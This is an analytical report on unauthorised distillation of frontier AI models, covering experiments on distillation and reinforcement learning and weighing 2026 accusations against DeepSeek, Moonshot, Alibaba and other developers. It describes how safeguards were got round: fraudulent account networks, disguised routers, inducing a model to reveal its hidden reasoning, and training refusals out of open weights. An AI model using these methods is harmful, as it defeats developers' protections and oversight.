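A company that copies a model has no reason to stop training the copy when the original model's answers run out. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same mathematics problems by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by one and then the other. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

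This seems to contradict DeepSeek's result, in which the distilled student easily beat the one trained by reinforcement learning. The teachers probably explain the difference. R1 was far stronger than anything a 32-billion-weight model could become through practice alone. The main teacher that Javaheri and colleagues used had only 14 billion weights and had itself learned by reinforcement learning on similar problems, so a student could gain about as much from practice as from imitating it.

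The reason for combining the two methods lies in how reinforcement learning works. The algorithm DeepSeek used for R1 favours the answers that score above the average of a group of 16. If all 16 are wrong, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

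1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 16, this is 1.6%, so practice on such a problem is nearly always wasted. If distillation raises *p* to 0.05, the chance rises to 56%. The student still fails 19 of 20 attempts, so a test that allows one attempt would show little improvement, but reinforcement learning now often has a success to reward.

Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to increase the number of problems their student models could solve in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve success on the first attempt. They attribute this to the loss function used in distillation, which heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher wrote. The student therefore spreads its probability over many approaches, including some that it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning then concentrates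 the probability on the approaches that work.

A test taken straight after distillation can understate what the teacher contributed. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, students that learned from less complete versions of the teacher's reasoning did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they were about level with students that had learned from full traces. Results were similar with small commercial models as teachers. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning still left a gap of 7.8 points on one test and 9.8 on the other. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, on a different kind of task, and probably with a much larger student. Javaheri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after distillation only to models with at most 3 billion weights, and tested only mathematics. It is not known whether summaries are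 as good as full traces for a frontier-sized student.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

The experiments used anything from 1,000 examples to 800,000. The largest public figure for unauthorised distillation is the more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers in February 2026. Anthropic didn't publish their length. If an exchange contains between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, which is an assumption, the total is

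16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

16,000,000 × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The exchanges amount to between 0.2% and 1.1% of that, so they could not replace pre-training. But they would make a large post-training set, with 20 times as many samples as DeepSeek used to train R1's students and 16,000 times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used.

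Lambert assumes longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. He compares this with the 20 billion tokens used for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, and thinks a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. He thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Nearly all of it would have gone to two of the three companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and Lambert expects these to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models.

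Some of those tokens would have been useless as training material. An exchange includes both the customer's request and the answer, and software that works on code often resends the same files and earlier messages with each request. In some exchanges, the customer asked Claude to grade answers, which produces very little text to imitate. No one outside the three companies knows how many exchanges they kept or which models they trained on them.

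Adding more text may not help much, either. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained the student on all 59,000 of their examples, it scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, one problem better than the 50.0% it reached with the selected 1,000. With 1,000 examples picked at random, it scored 36.7%, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. The companies could have collected enough material from the 16 million exchanges to teach a capable model many skills, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any model improved.

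### What the student still needs

In every successful experiment, the student was already a capable model. Such models have become much easier to obtain since 2023 because strong open-weight models are free to download. But a student's abilities before training still limit what it can do afterwards. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured this limit for small students trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. Every student became more accurate on a single attempt. But none could solve as many problems in one attempt as it had solved in many attempts before training, and the set of problems each student could solve at all barely changed. Problems that a student had never solved before training contributed at most an eighth of the gain.

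A student that imitates the teacher's text is less restricted, because it trains on solutions it would never have written. Javaheri and colleagues found that this kind of distillation widened the range of problems their students could solve. The student must still be able to follow the solutions, and small models often cannot.

The company also needs skilled engineers. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student gained 16.2 points of accuracy from its teacher, while another, trained in a similar way from a different teacher, collapsed into a few useless patterns. It had learned to recognise which answers its teacher preferred, but not to solve problems. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and he calls distillation from a closed model "fundamentally a research problem".

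The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it trains on, so one pass through 160 billion tokens would take about 1% of the computing power needed to pre-train the same model on 14.8 trillion. Most of the demand for chips comes from reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the computing power in that stage goes into generating answers, which the student model has to produce itself, so a company cannot replace them with answers bought from a competitor. Anthropic agrees that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and argues that restricting chip exports therefore limits copying as well as ordinary training.

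A teacher can save some of this effort, though. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, the full method scored 59.8 on the main test. The score was 52.1 when the student learned from its own successful attempts instead of the teacher's advice, and 47.5 when it could consult the teacher and practise with rewards but had no separate step for learning from the advice. So the teacher's help added 7.7 points, but only when training included a step that turned it into lasting ability.

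### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Training a student only to imitate its teacher does not push it to surpass the teacher, since its training error is smallest when the two match. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student scored about 7 points below R1 on AIME 2024, and the student model trained by Muennighoff and colleagues scored just below the Gemini model.

A developer can get around this limit in several ways. The simplest is to discard the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher solves a problem six times out of ten and the developer can check the answers, the developer can train the student on only the correct ones, which are better than the teacher's average work. A developer can also take the best answers from several teachers. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a test or a known solution, so the student can keep improving after it has learned all it can from the teacher.

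In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student model with 8 billion weights averaged 76.11% on six benchmarks after distillation from a teacher with 30 billion weights, which averaged 73.82%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher left the student below the teacher, so its lead came from the improved method. Both models were open-weight, so the researchers had much fuller access to the teacher than customers of a closed model have. The lead was small, and much of it was on competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

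Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. He thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to overtake American ones through distillation, but he rejects the argument that distillation makes overtaking impossible. A company that depends on a competitor's outputs has to wait for the competitor to release a model. After that, how capable its student model becomes depends on the company's own training.

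### Refusals and other safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, but a student model may not learn to refuse them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Anthropic considers the safeguards unlikely to carry over to the copy.

Whether a model's safeguards pass to the copy depends partly on whether they appear in the copy's training data. A refusal is an output like any other, so a student can learn it from examples. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations of ChatGPT produced much less toxic text than the base models did, because they had picked up ChatGPT's caution along with its style. But a company that wants mathematics or code has little reason to ask dangerous questions, and would probably delete any refusals from its data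 as useless, so the student would see very few of them among many thousands of examples of the teacher's skill.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. Developers run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests or answers, and they monitor accounts for misuse. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos, which only approved organisations can use. Training a student model on Fable's answers would not reproduce Fable's classifiers, so the student's developer would have to build its own.

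That developer may do so, and distillation does not prevent it from training refusals into the student. But if it releases the student's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without classifiers and train the refusals away. The same is true of open-weight models that were not distilled. Distillation makes the problem worse when it gives an open-weight model dangerous skills it would otherwise have lacked. OpenAI's experiment suggests this can happen even if the teacher refuses every harmful request, because the student in that experiment became better at attacking software by training on defensive work.

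### How much of rivals' progress comes from distillation

None of these experiments measured a frontier model made by one of the accused companies, and opinions about those models differ widely. Anthropic says that the rapid advances of the Chinese developers it accuses depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. On this view, people are wrong to cite those advances as proof that export controls have failed, because the controls hold back everything except the copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeats the claim that distillation has done much to help foreign developers keep pace.

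Lambert thinks it fair for Anthropic to be concerned, but doubts that distillation is crucial to how good the Chinese developers are at post-training. He says a developer that hasn't yet built its own training programme for a skill can improve enormously by collecting data from the leading model, and he thought Claude's ability to carry out long tasks with software tools was especially worth copying in early 2026. But he says much of what people call distillation is routine data processing that many models could do. He also takes the Chinese developers' published research as evidence that they are excellent at reinforcement learning, which they could not have copied from anyone's API. He thinks a competitor's API is mainly a substitute for computing power for a company that cannot get enough chips.

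Anthropic and Lambert both have something at stake. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses. Lambert builds the open Olmo models, which Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says are distilled from a mixture of open and closed models. The article adds that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, so American developers also train on Chinese outputs.

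Settling the matter would require training the same model twice, with and without the competitor's outputs, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. Anthropic can see the queries but not the training that followed, and Lambert can see only what the companies publish. The experiments fit Lambert's account better. Distillation added a great deal when the student model was strong, the skill was narrow and the teacher model showed its reasoning, but much of the final ability came from the base model and reinforcement learning. A company that lacked these could not have used 16 million exchanges to build a frontier model, but one that had them could have gained months of progress on the skills it chose to copy. In programming and computer security, even one such skill may be worth protecting.

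## OpenAI's allegation against DeepSeek

OpenAI's January 2025 accusation against DeepSeek was the first accusation of unauthorised distillation to attract worldwide attention. It contains four separate claims: that accounts linked to DeepSeek collected outputs from OpenAI's models, that DeepSeek trained on those outputs, that the outputs made its models much better, and that DeepSeek could not have built such models without them. People often reduce these to the claim that DeepSeek copied ChatGPT to make R1, but the evidence for the first of the four is much stronger than the evidence for the last.

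### January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. It reported that R1 equalled or beat the leading American models on a range of tests and had cost far less to build. On 27 January, technology companies lost almost $1 trillion in market value.

Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's outputs without permission. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024, and believed they might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The Decoder reported that both companies then blocked the accounts. The timing makes the suspicion plausible,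 since anyone who collected outputs that autumn could have used them in V3 or R1.

On 28 January, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models, but he did not say what the evidence was. OpenAI was more cautious. In Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, a spokesperson said the company was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, and would share information as it learned more. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

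*DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to give details when asked about its evidence. The company has still not published the names of the accounts, the number or content of their queries, or its reasons for connecting them to DeepSeek. Even complete records would show only what left OpenAI's servers. Nolan points out that OpenAI could struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek did without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

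Outsiders could examine only the models. Willison, a programmer who tests new models on a blog, asked V3 what model it was, and it answered that it was based on OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture. Asked again through a different tool, it correctly gave its name as DeepSeek-V3. The first answer suggests that V3's training data contained text from or about OpenAI's models. The web is full of such text, so the answer doesn't show that DeepSeek collected it on purpose.

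### The memo to Congress

OpenAI began raising its concerns privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities that OpenAI and other American developers had created.

In the memo, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers", according to a Reuters report carried by The News. A router passes a customer's requests on to models from several developers, so the developer may see only the router and not the customer. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, for use in distillation. It alleged that DeepSeek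 used unauthorised resellers too, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that wants stronger protection against Chinese copying. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained about other Chinese developers and university laboratories.

This accusation was stronger than the one a year earlier, when OpenAI cited "indications." OpenAI now said it knew of the conduct, attributed it to DeepSeek's employees, and said their purpose was distillation. But OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and neither the Bloomberg nor the Reuters report gives the number of queries or explains how OpenAI identified the employees. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

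The memo is also limited evidence about the original R1. Its most specific claims are about efforts to get around restrictions, some using methods that OpenAI called new, and Bloomberg described the aim as training the next generation of R1. If DeepSeek's staff were disguising their requests in late 2025, it is more believable that they collected outputs in 2024, but that doesn't show what went into the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

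People in Washington soon stopped making this distinction. In written testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. Mahmood added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used "external data" to improve R1, which could easily be taken for an admission of distillation. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek does describe adding a good deal of training data to the results of reinforcement learning, but it attributes the reasoning examples to its own models and to human annotators.

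### DeepSeek's account of how it built R1

DeepSeek had given its most detailed answer five months before the memo, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. The paper's main evidence is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained without giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek started from V3's base model, which had been through pre-training only. It gave the model problems with answers that software could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a simple format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write much longer answers, check its own work and try alternative approaches.

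R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several further stages. The paper gives scores for the models DeepSeek produced along the way. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, measures how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answers to general requests over another model's.

| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
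|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3's base model | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

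R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics, so if DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero is accurate, very little of R1's mathematical ability can have come from imitation. R1's improvement over R1-Zero on general requests was very large, and it came in training stages that used text and judgements from other models.

DeepSeek says these other models were its own. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that R1-Zero wrote the first few thousand examples, software discarded those with wrong answers or poor formatting, and V3 tidied up the rest. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style as examples to follow, and checked the results. For the next round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek took about 600,000 reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1, keeping only those with correct answers. It added about 200,000 other samples, such as writing, translation and factual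 questions, some of which came from V3's fine-tuning data.

DeepSeek's denials address pre-training text and reasoning examples, but not V3's fine-tuning data, in particular the ordinary answers in it. On pre-training, DeepSeek denies intentionally adding text by OpenAI's models in the last phase, but concedes that some web pages contained many answers from those models, and that V3's base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. On reasoning examples, Scientific American reported that the researchers told Nature's referees R1 had not learned by copying ones generated by OpenAI's models.

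This gap matters because DeepSeek used V3 to tidy R1's first training examples, supply data for general requests, judge some of the reasoning samples, and rank the answers used to train R1's reward model for helpfulness. If DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on ChatGPT's answers, some of ChatGPT's behaviour could have reached R1 without OpenAI's outputs appearing in R1's own training data. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on transparency, gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, and found that the company had not fully explained where the data for turning V3 into R1 came from.

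DeepSeek would not have needed much text, either. R1's fine-tuning set includes about 178,000 general samples averaging 1,420 tokens each, or roughly 250 million tokens in total. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that much text would cost about $2,500. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek bought it, but such a purchase would be too small to show up in any estimate of the company's spending.

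Independent researchers found the reply fairly persuasive on the main point. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that it was as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for Nature, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method showed that it was probably good enough without them.

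### OpenAI's hidden reasoning

There is also a technical objection to the accusation. The obvious teacher for R1 was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from its customers, so DeepSeek had no ordinary way to get them and could not have built R1 simply by training a model to imitate them.

Nolan replies that o1's visible answers also went step by step, which could have been enough to help train a rival. They could have helped, but probably much less than the traces would have, since in OpenAI's 2026 experiment a student model learned clearly less even from summaries of reasoning than from the traces themselves.

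A better reply is that a capable base model needs very few examples. DeepSeek reports that a few thousand raised V3's base model from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME 2024. Someone could collect that many without seeing inside o1, for instance by asking an ordinary chatbot to solve problems in detail and check its own work. The first version of DeepSeek's paper, quoted by Stanford CRFM, listed "directly prompting models" for such answers among the approaches explored, but didn't say which models. The later version is much more specific and mentions only DeepSeek's own models. The earlier wording is consistent with the later account, but also with some use of a competitor's model.

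A developer can also use a competitor's model for everyday answers, exercises and grades, none of which requires access to hidden traces. OpenAI's secrecy therefore rules out R1 being simply a copy of o1, but OpenAI's outputs could still have helped.

R1-Zero's faults are harder to reconcile with copying. If DeepSeek had secretly trained it on o1's answers, it would probably have picked up their tidy style, since style is the easiest thing for a model to learn from another model's outputs. Instead, its answers were disorderly and mixed two languages. DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights along with R1's, so anyone can run the model and confirm that it writes this way.

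### The security agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the US government formally accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling US companies' models on an industrial scale. The accusation appears in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1, and that this reduced its computing and research costs. They believe the Chinese government probably knew, and they consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

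The agencies may have intelligence that OpenAI and Microsoft lack, but their section on DeepSeek gives conclusions without the supporting records. They name 12 American models from which they say DeepSeek distilled "specialized training data and capabilities". They also list the capabilities the company sought, including legal work, creative writing, question answering and agentic functions (carrying out tasks with software tools).

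The advisory's list of teacher models doesn't include o1, and its list of skills doesn't include mathematics, although the agencies do mention mathematics in their section on another company, Moonshot AI. R1 became famous as a rival to o1 that was very good at mathematics, so the advisory gives little support to the idea that DeepSeek got that ability from OpenAI. The advisory is more consistent with DeepSeek using American models for general fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek's denials are also weakest on that point.

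The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data that the company obtained by distillation. The price of that data would probably add little. At the same assumed price of $10 per million tokens, even ten billion tokens would cost only $100,000, less than 2% of $5.6 million. The more important omission could be the much larger sum that American developers spent building the teacher models.

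The chronology is a more serious problem. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 and V3. The agencies might have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, so the table shows which of the 12 models were available before each original and updated release. It treats "GPT-4 Mini" as GPT-4o mini and "GPT-4 Nano" as GPT-4.1 nano, the closest products that OpenAI sold.

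| DeepSeek model | Release | Teachers on the agencies' list that had become available since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, GPT-4 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
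| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Only three of the 12 could have contributed to the original V3 and R1. Five more could have contributed to the updates. R1-0528 came out in late May 2025, within the agencies' period, and FDD notes that some developers suspected it had learned from Google's Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 4 had been available for only six days by then, so it can hardly have contributed much.

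The updates do not explain the other four models. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, which might still count as the middle of the year, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, the list of teacher models makes sense, but the copying must have continued until at least the autumn. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, because DeepSeek could not have collected outputs from unreleased models.

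The agencies most likely combined records from a longer period and summarised them carelessly. They are more likely to have misdated DeepSeek's queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than to have invented them. The error therefore casts little doubt on the claim that DeepSeek collected outputs from American models, but much more on the claim that these outputs were used to train R1 and V3, because an agency that had traced particular outputs into a particular model would know which came first.

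### How strong the evidence is

The claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek collected outputs is well supported. Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw the collection in 2024, OpenAI described it in 2026, and the security agencies repeated the claim. Anthropic separately attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. These sources are not fully independent, since Microsoft and OpenAI are partners and the agencies may have relied on what the companies told them. None has published the records that would let an outsider check the link to DeepSeek. But OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors who examined different servers, and DeepSeek's published replies discuss its training data without addressing whether its staff queried American models.

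DeepSeek probably used some of these outputs in training, but this hasn't been proven. AI developers also query competitors' models to test them or to get help with programming, so a large number of requests doesn't by itself show that the purpose was training. The disguised requests and the software written to collect answers in bulk do suggest training, if OpenAI describes them correctly. The memo and the advisory both support the claim for versions released from spring 2025 onwards. OpenAI's outputs could plausibly have reached the original R1 through V3's fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek admits to accidental exposure through web pages, but there is no public evidence of deliberate use. DeepSeek could do a lot to settle the question by publishing V3's fine-tuning data.

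The evidence that OpenAI's outputs materially improved R1 or V3 is weak. The agencies say that distillation shortened development and saved money, but they give no measurement for either model. If the outputs did improve something, it was most likely R1's answers to general requests, which got much better in the training stages that depended on V3. But nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether V3 benefited from any OpenAI outputs besides those in its web data. R1's mathematical reasoning is the least likely part to have benefited.

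Most of the evidence is against the claim that DeepSeek could not have built R1 without querying OpenAI's models. R1-Zero nearly matched R1 in mathematics through reinforcement learning alone, and other laboratories' replications suggest that the method works. These experiments show that a developer didn't need to query OpenAI's models, but not what it could have achieved if those models had never existed, because the recent web pages used to pre-train a base model almost certainly include some of their text. If so, blocking every suspicious account in 2024 might have made R1 worse at conversation or delayed its release, but DeepSeek would still have had a strong reasoning model. A government veto over the sale of OpenAI would not have prevented that either.

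## The accusations of 2026 and the ways outputs were obtained

In 2026, American companies and officials extended the accusation from DeepSeek to at least seven other Chinese companies. The alleged number of exchanges also rose, from about 16 million with Anthropic's Claude in February to about 190 million in September. Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has described its evidence in more detail than any other accuser but has not published the underlying records.

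### February to July

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and at using software tools to carry out tasks. DeepSeek's requests were more varied. Some were for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted in order to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

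Google's complaint in the same month was much smaller, describing a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* counts Google among three developers that blamed Chinese companies in February. *Adversarial Distillation* says that Google did not explicitly identify anyone, but elsewhere lists Google among developers that attribute campaigns to particular Chinese entities.

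The White House made its own accusation on 23 April. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in a memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that campaigns based mainly in China used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". A week earlier, the House Select Committee on China announced an investigation in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), which covers distillation as well as smuggled chips.

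In June, Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts the number of exchanges at 28.8 million. Lawfare reports that they took place between 22 April and 5 June, and that Anthropic blamed operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones on several tests, and American officials began to threaten sanctions over distillation.

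### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
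| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gives no overall total, but these figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 80% of them from Alibaba. Assuming again that each exchange is 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, that is between 380 billion and 1.9 trillion tokens. There is no figure for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax.

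In February, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges looked too few to matter much, but if Anthropic is right, it made 80 times as many in two weeks in July. The July exchanges came far too late to have helped R1, but they make it harder to argue that DeepSeek has little use for American models.

Alibaba's total and the figure in the June letter cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. Even if all 28.8 million earlier exchanges took place after 1 May, 122 million would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the average in the letter, though below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Either Alibaba's use grew very fast or Anthropic later traced older traffic it had missed.

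An exchange is not always a training example. Anthropic says most of Zhipu's requests asked Claude to clean up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to research new model designs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 151 million includes those requests.

Some of the requests came from the accused companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected customers who were using programming tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, MiMo, then replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo partly to gather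 more sessions.

If this is accurate, the customers had good reason to be angry. One of them, probably connected to the Chinese military, had asked what looked like Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person, and the request went to an American company. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded contained working credentials for a Russian government database. The forwarding also makes the count of requests harder to interpret, because Moonshot may have sent some to Claude only to give its customers better answers, though Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them for training.

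### OpenAI's accusation against people linked to Moonshot

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract the reasoning that its models hide from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a little suspicious activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 prompts fitting the same pattern from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. The users had taken encrypted reasoning from one conversation and induced the model to write it out in plain text in another. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that allowed this.

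This was tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes. It involved four prompts per user over two days, while Alibaba's traffic peaked at more than 800 exchanges per account in a day. With so few prompts per user, each user looks ordinary, so a developer has to connect thousands of accounts before it can see the campaign.

OpenAI said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related, and attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot. It published no technical evidence for this, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". The same day, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) described the statement as accusing Moonshot itself of wide-scale distillation to improve its models. Press coverage had also departed from the company's wording in February, when Fortune (2026) wrote that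 Anthropic accused the three companies of violating "corporate law". Anthropic's post accused them of breaking its terms of service and its restrictions on where customers may be.

Anthropic's September report supports OpenAI's account, describing Moonshot and DeepSeek using essentially the same method on Claude. So two competitors examining their own servers connected the method to Moonshot. But their conclusions may not be fully independent, because American developers share information about such campaigns, and OpenAI says it passed details of this one to groups including the Frontier Model Forum.

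### The security agencies and Congress

The advisory that NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September names five companies besides DeepSeek. It covers Moonshot in the most detail, accusing it of using data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies say Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's programming, customer-service dialogue and image creation. They accuse MiniMax of using Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model, and of trying to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also accuse StepFun of using nine Claude and GPT models for its Step 4 model, and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

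The claim about Fable 5 is the most important of these because Fable was Anthropic's best generally available model. Public evidence doesn't confirm the claim. Anthropic says that one of its distillation cases involved a model of that class, without specifying which. Its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus, a less capable model. Anthropic does describe a different company, Zhipu, trying to copy Fable. Zhipu's staff wanted Fable's computer-security skills, but gave up because of its safeguards and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model.

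There are errors of detail here, as in the agencies' section on DeepSeek. Google released Gemini 3 Pro a month after MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, so MiniMax could have used it only for a later version. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose answers a company can collect without an OpenAI account, fraudulent or not.

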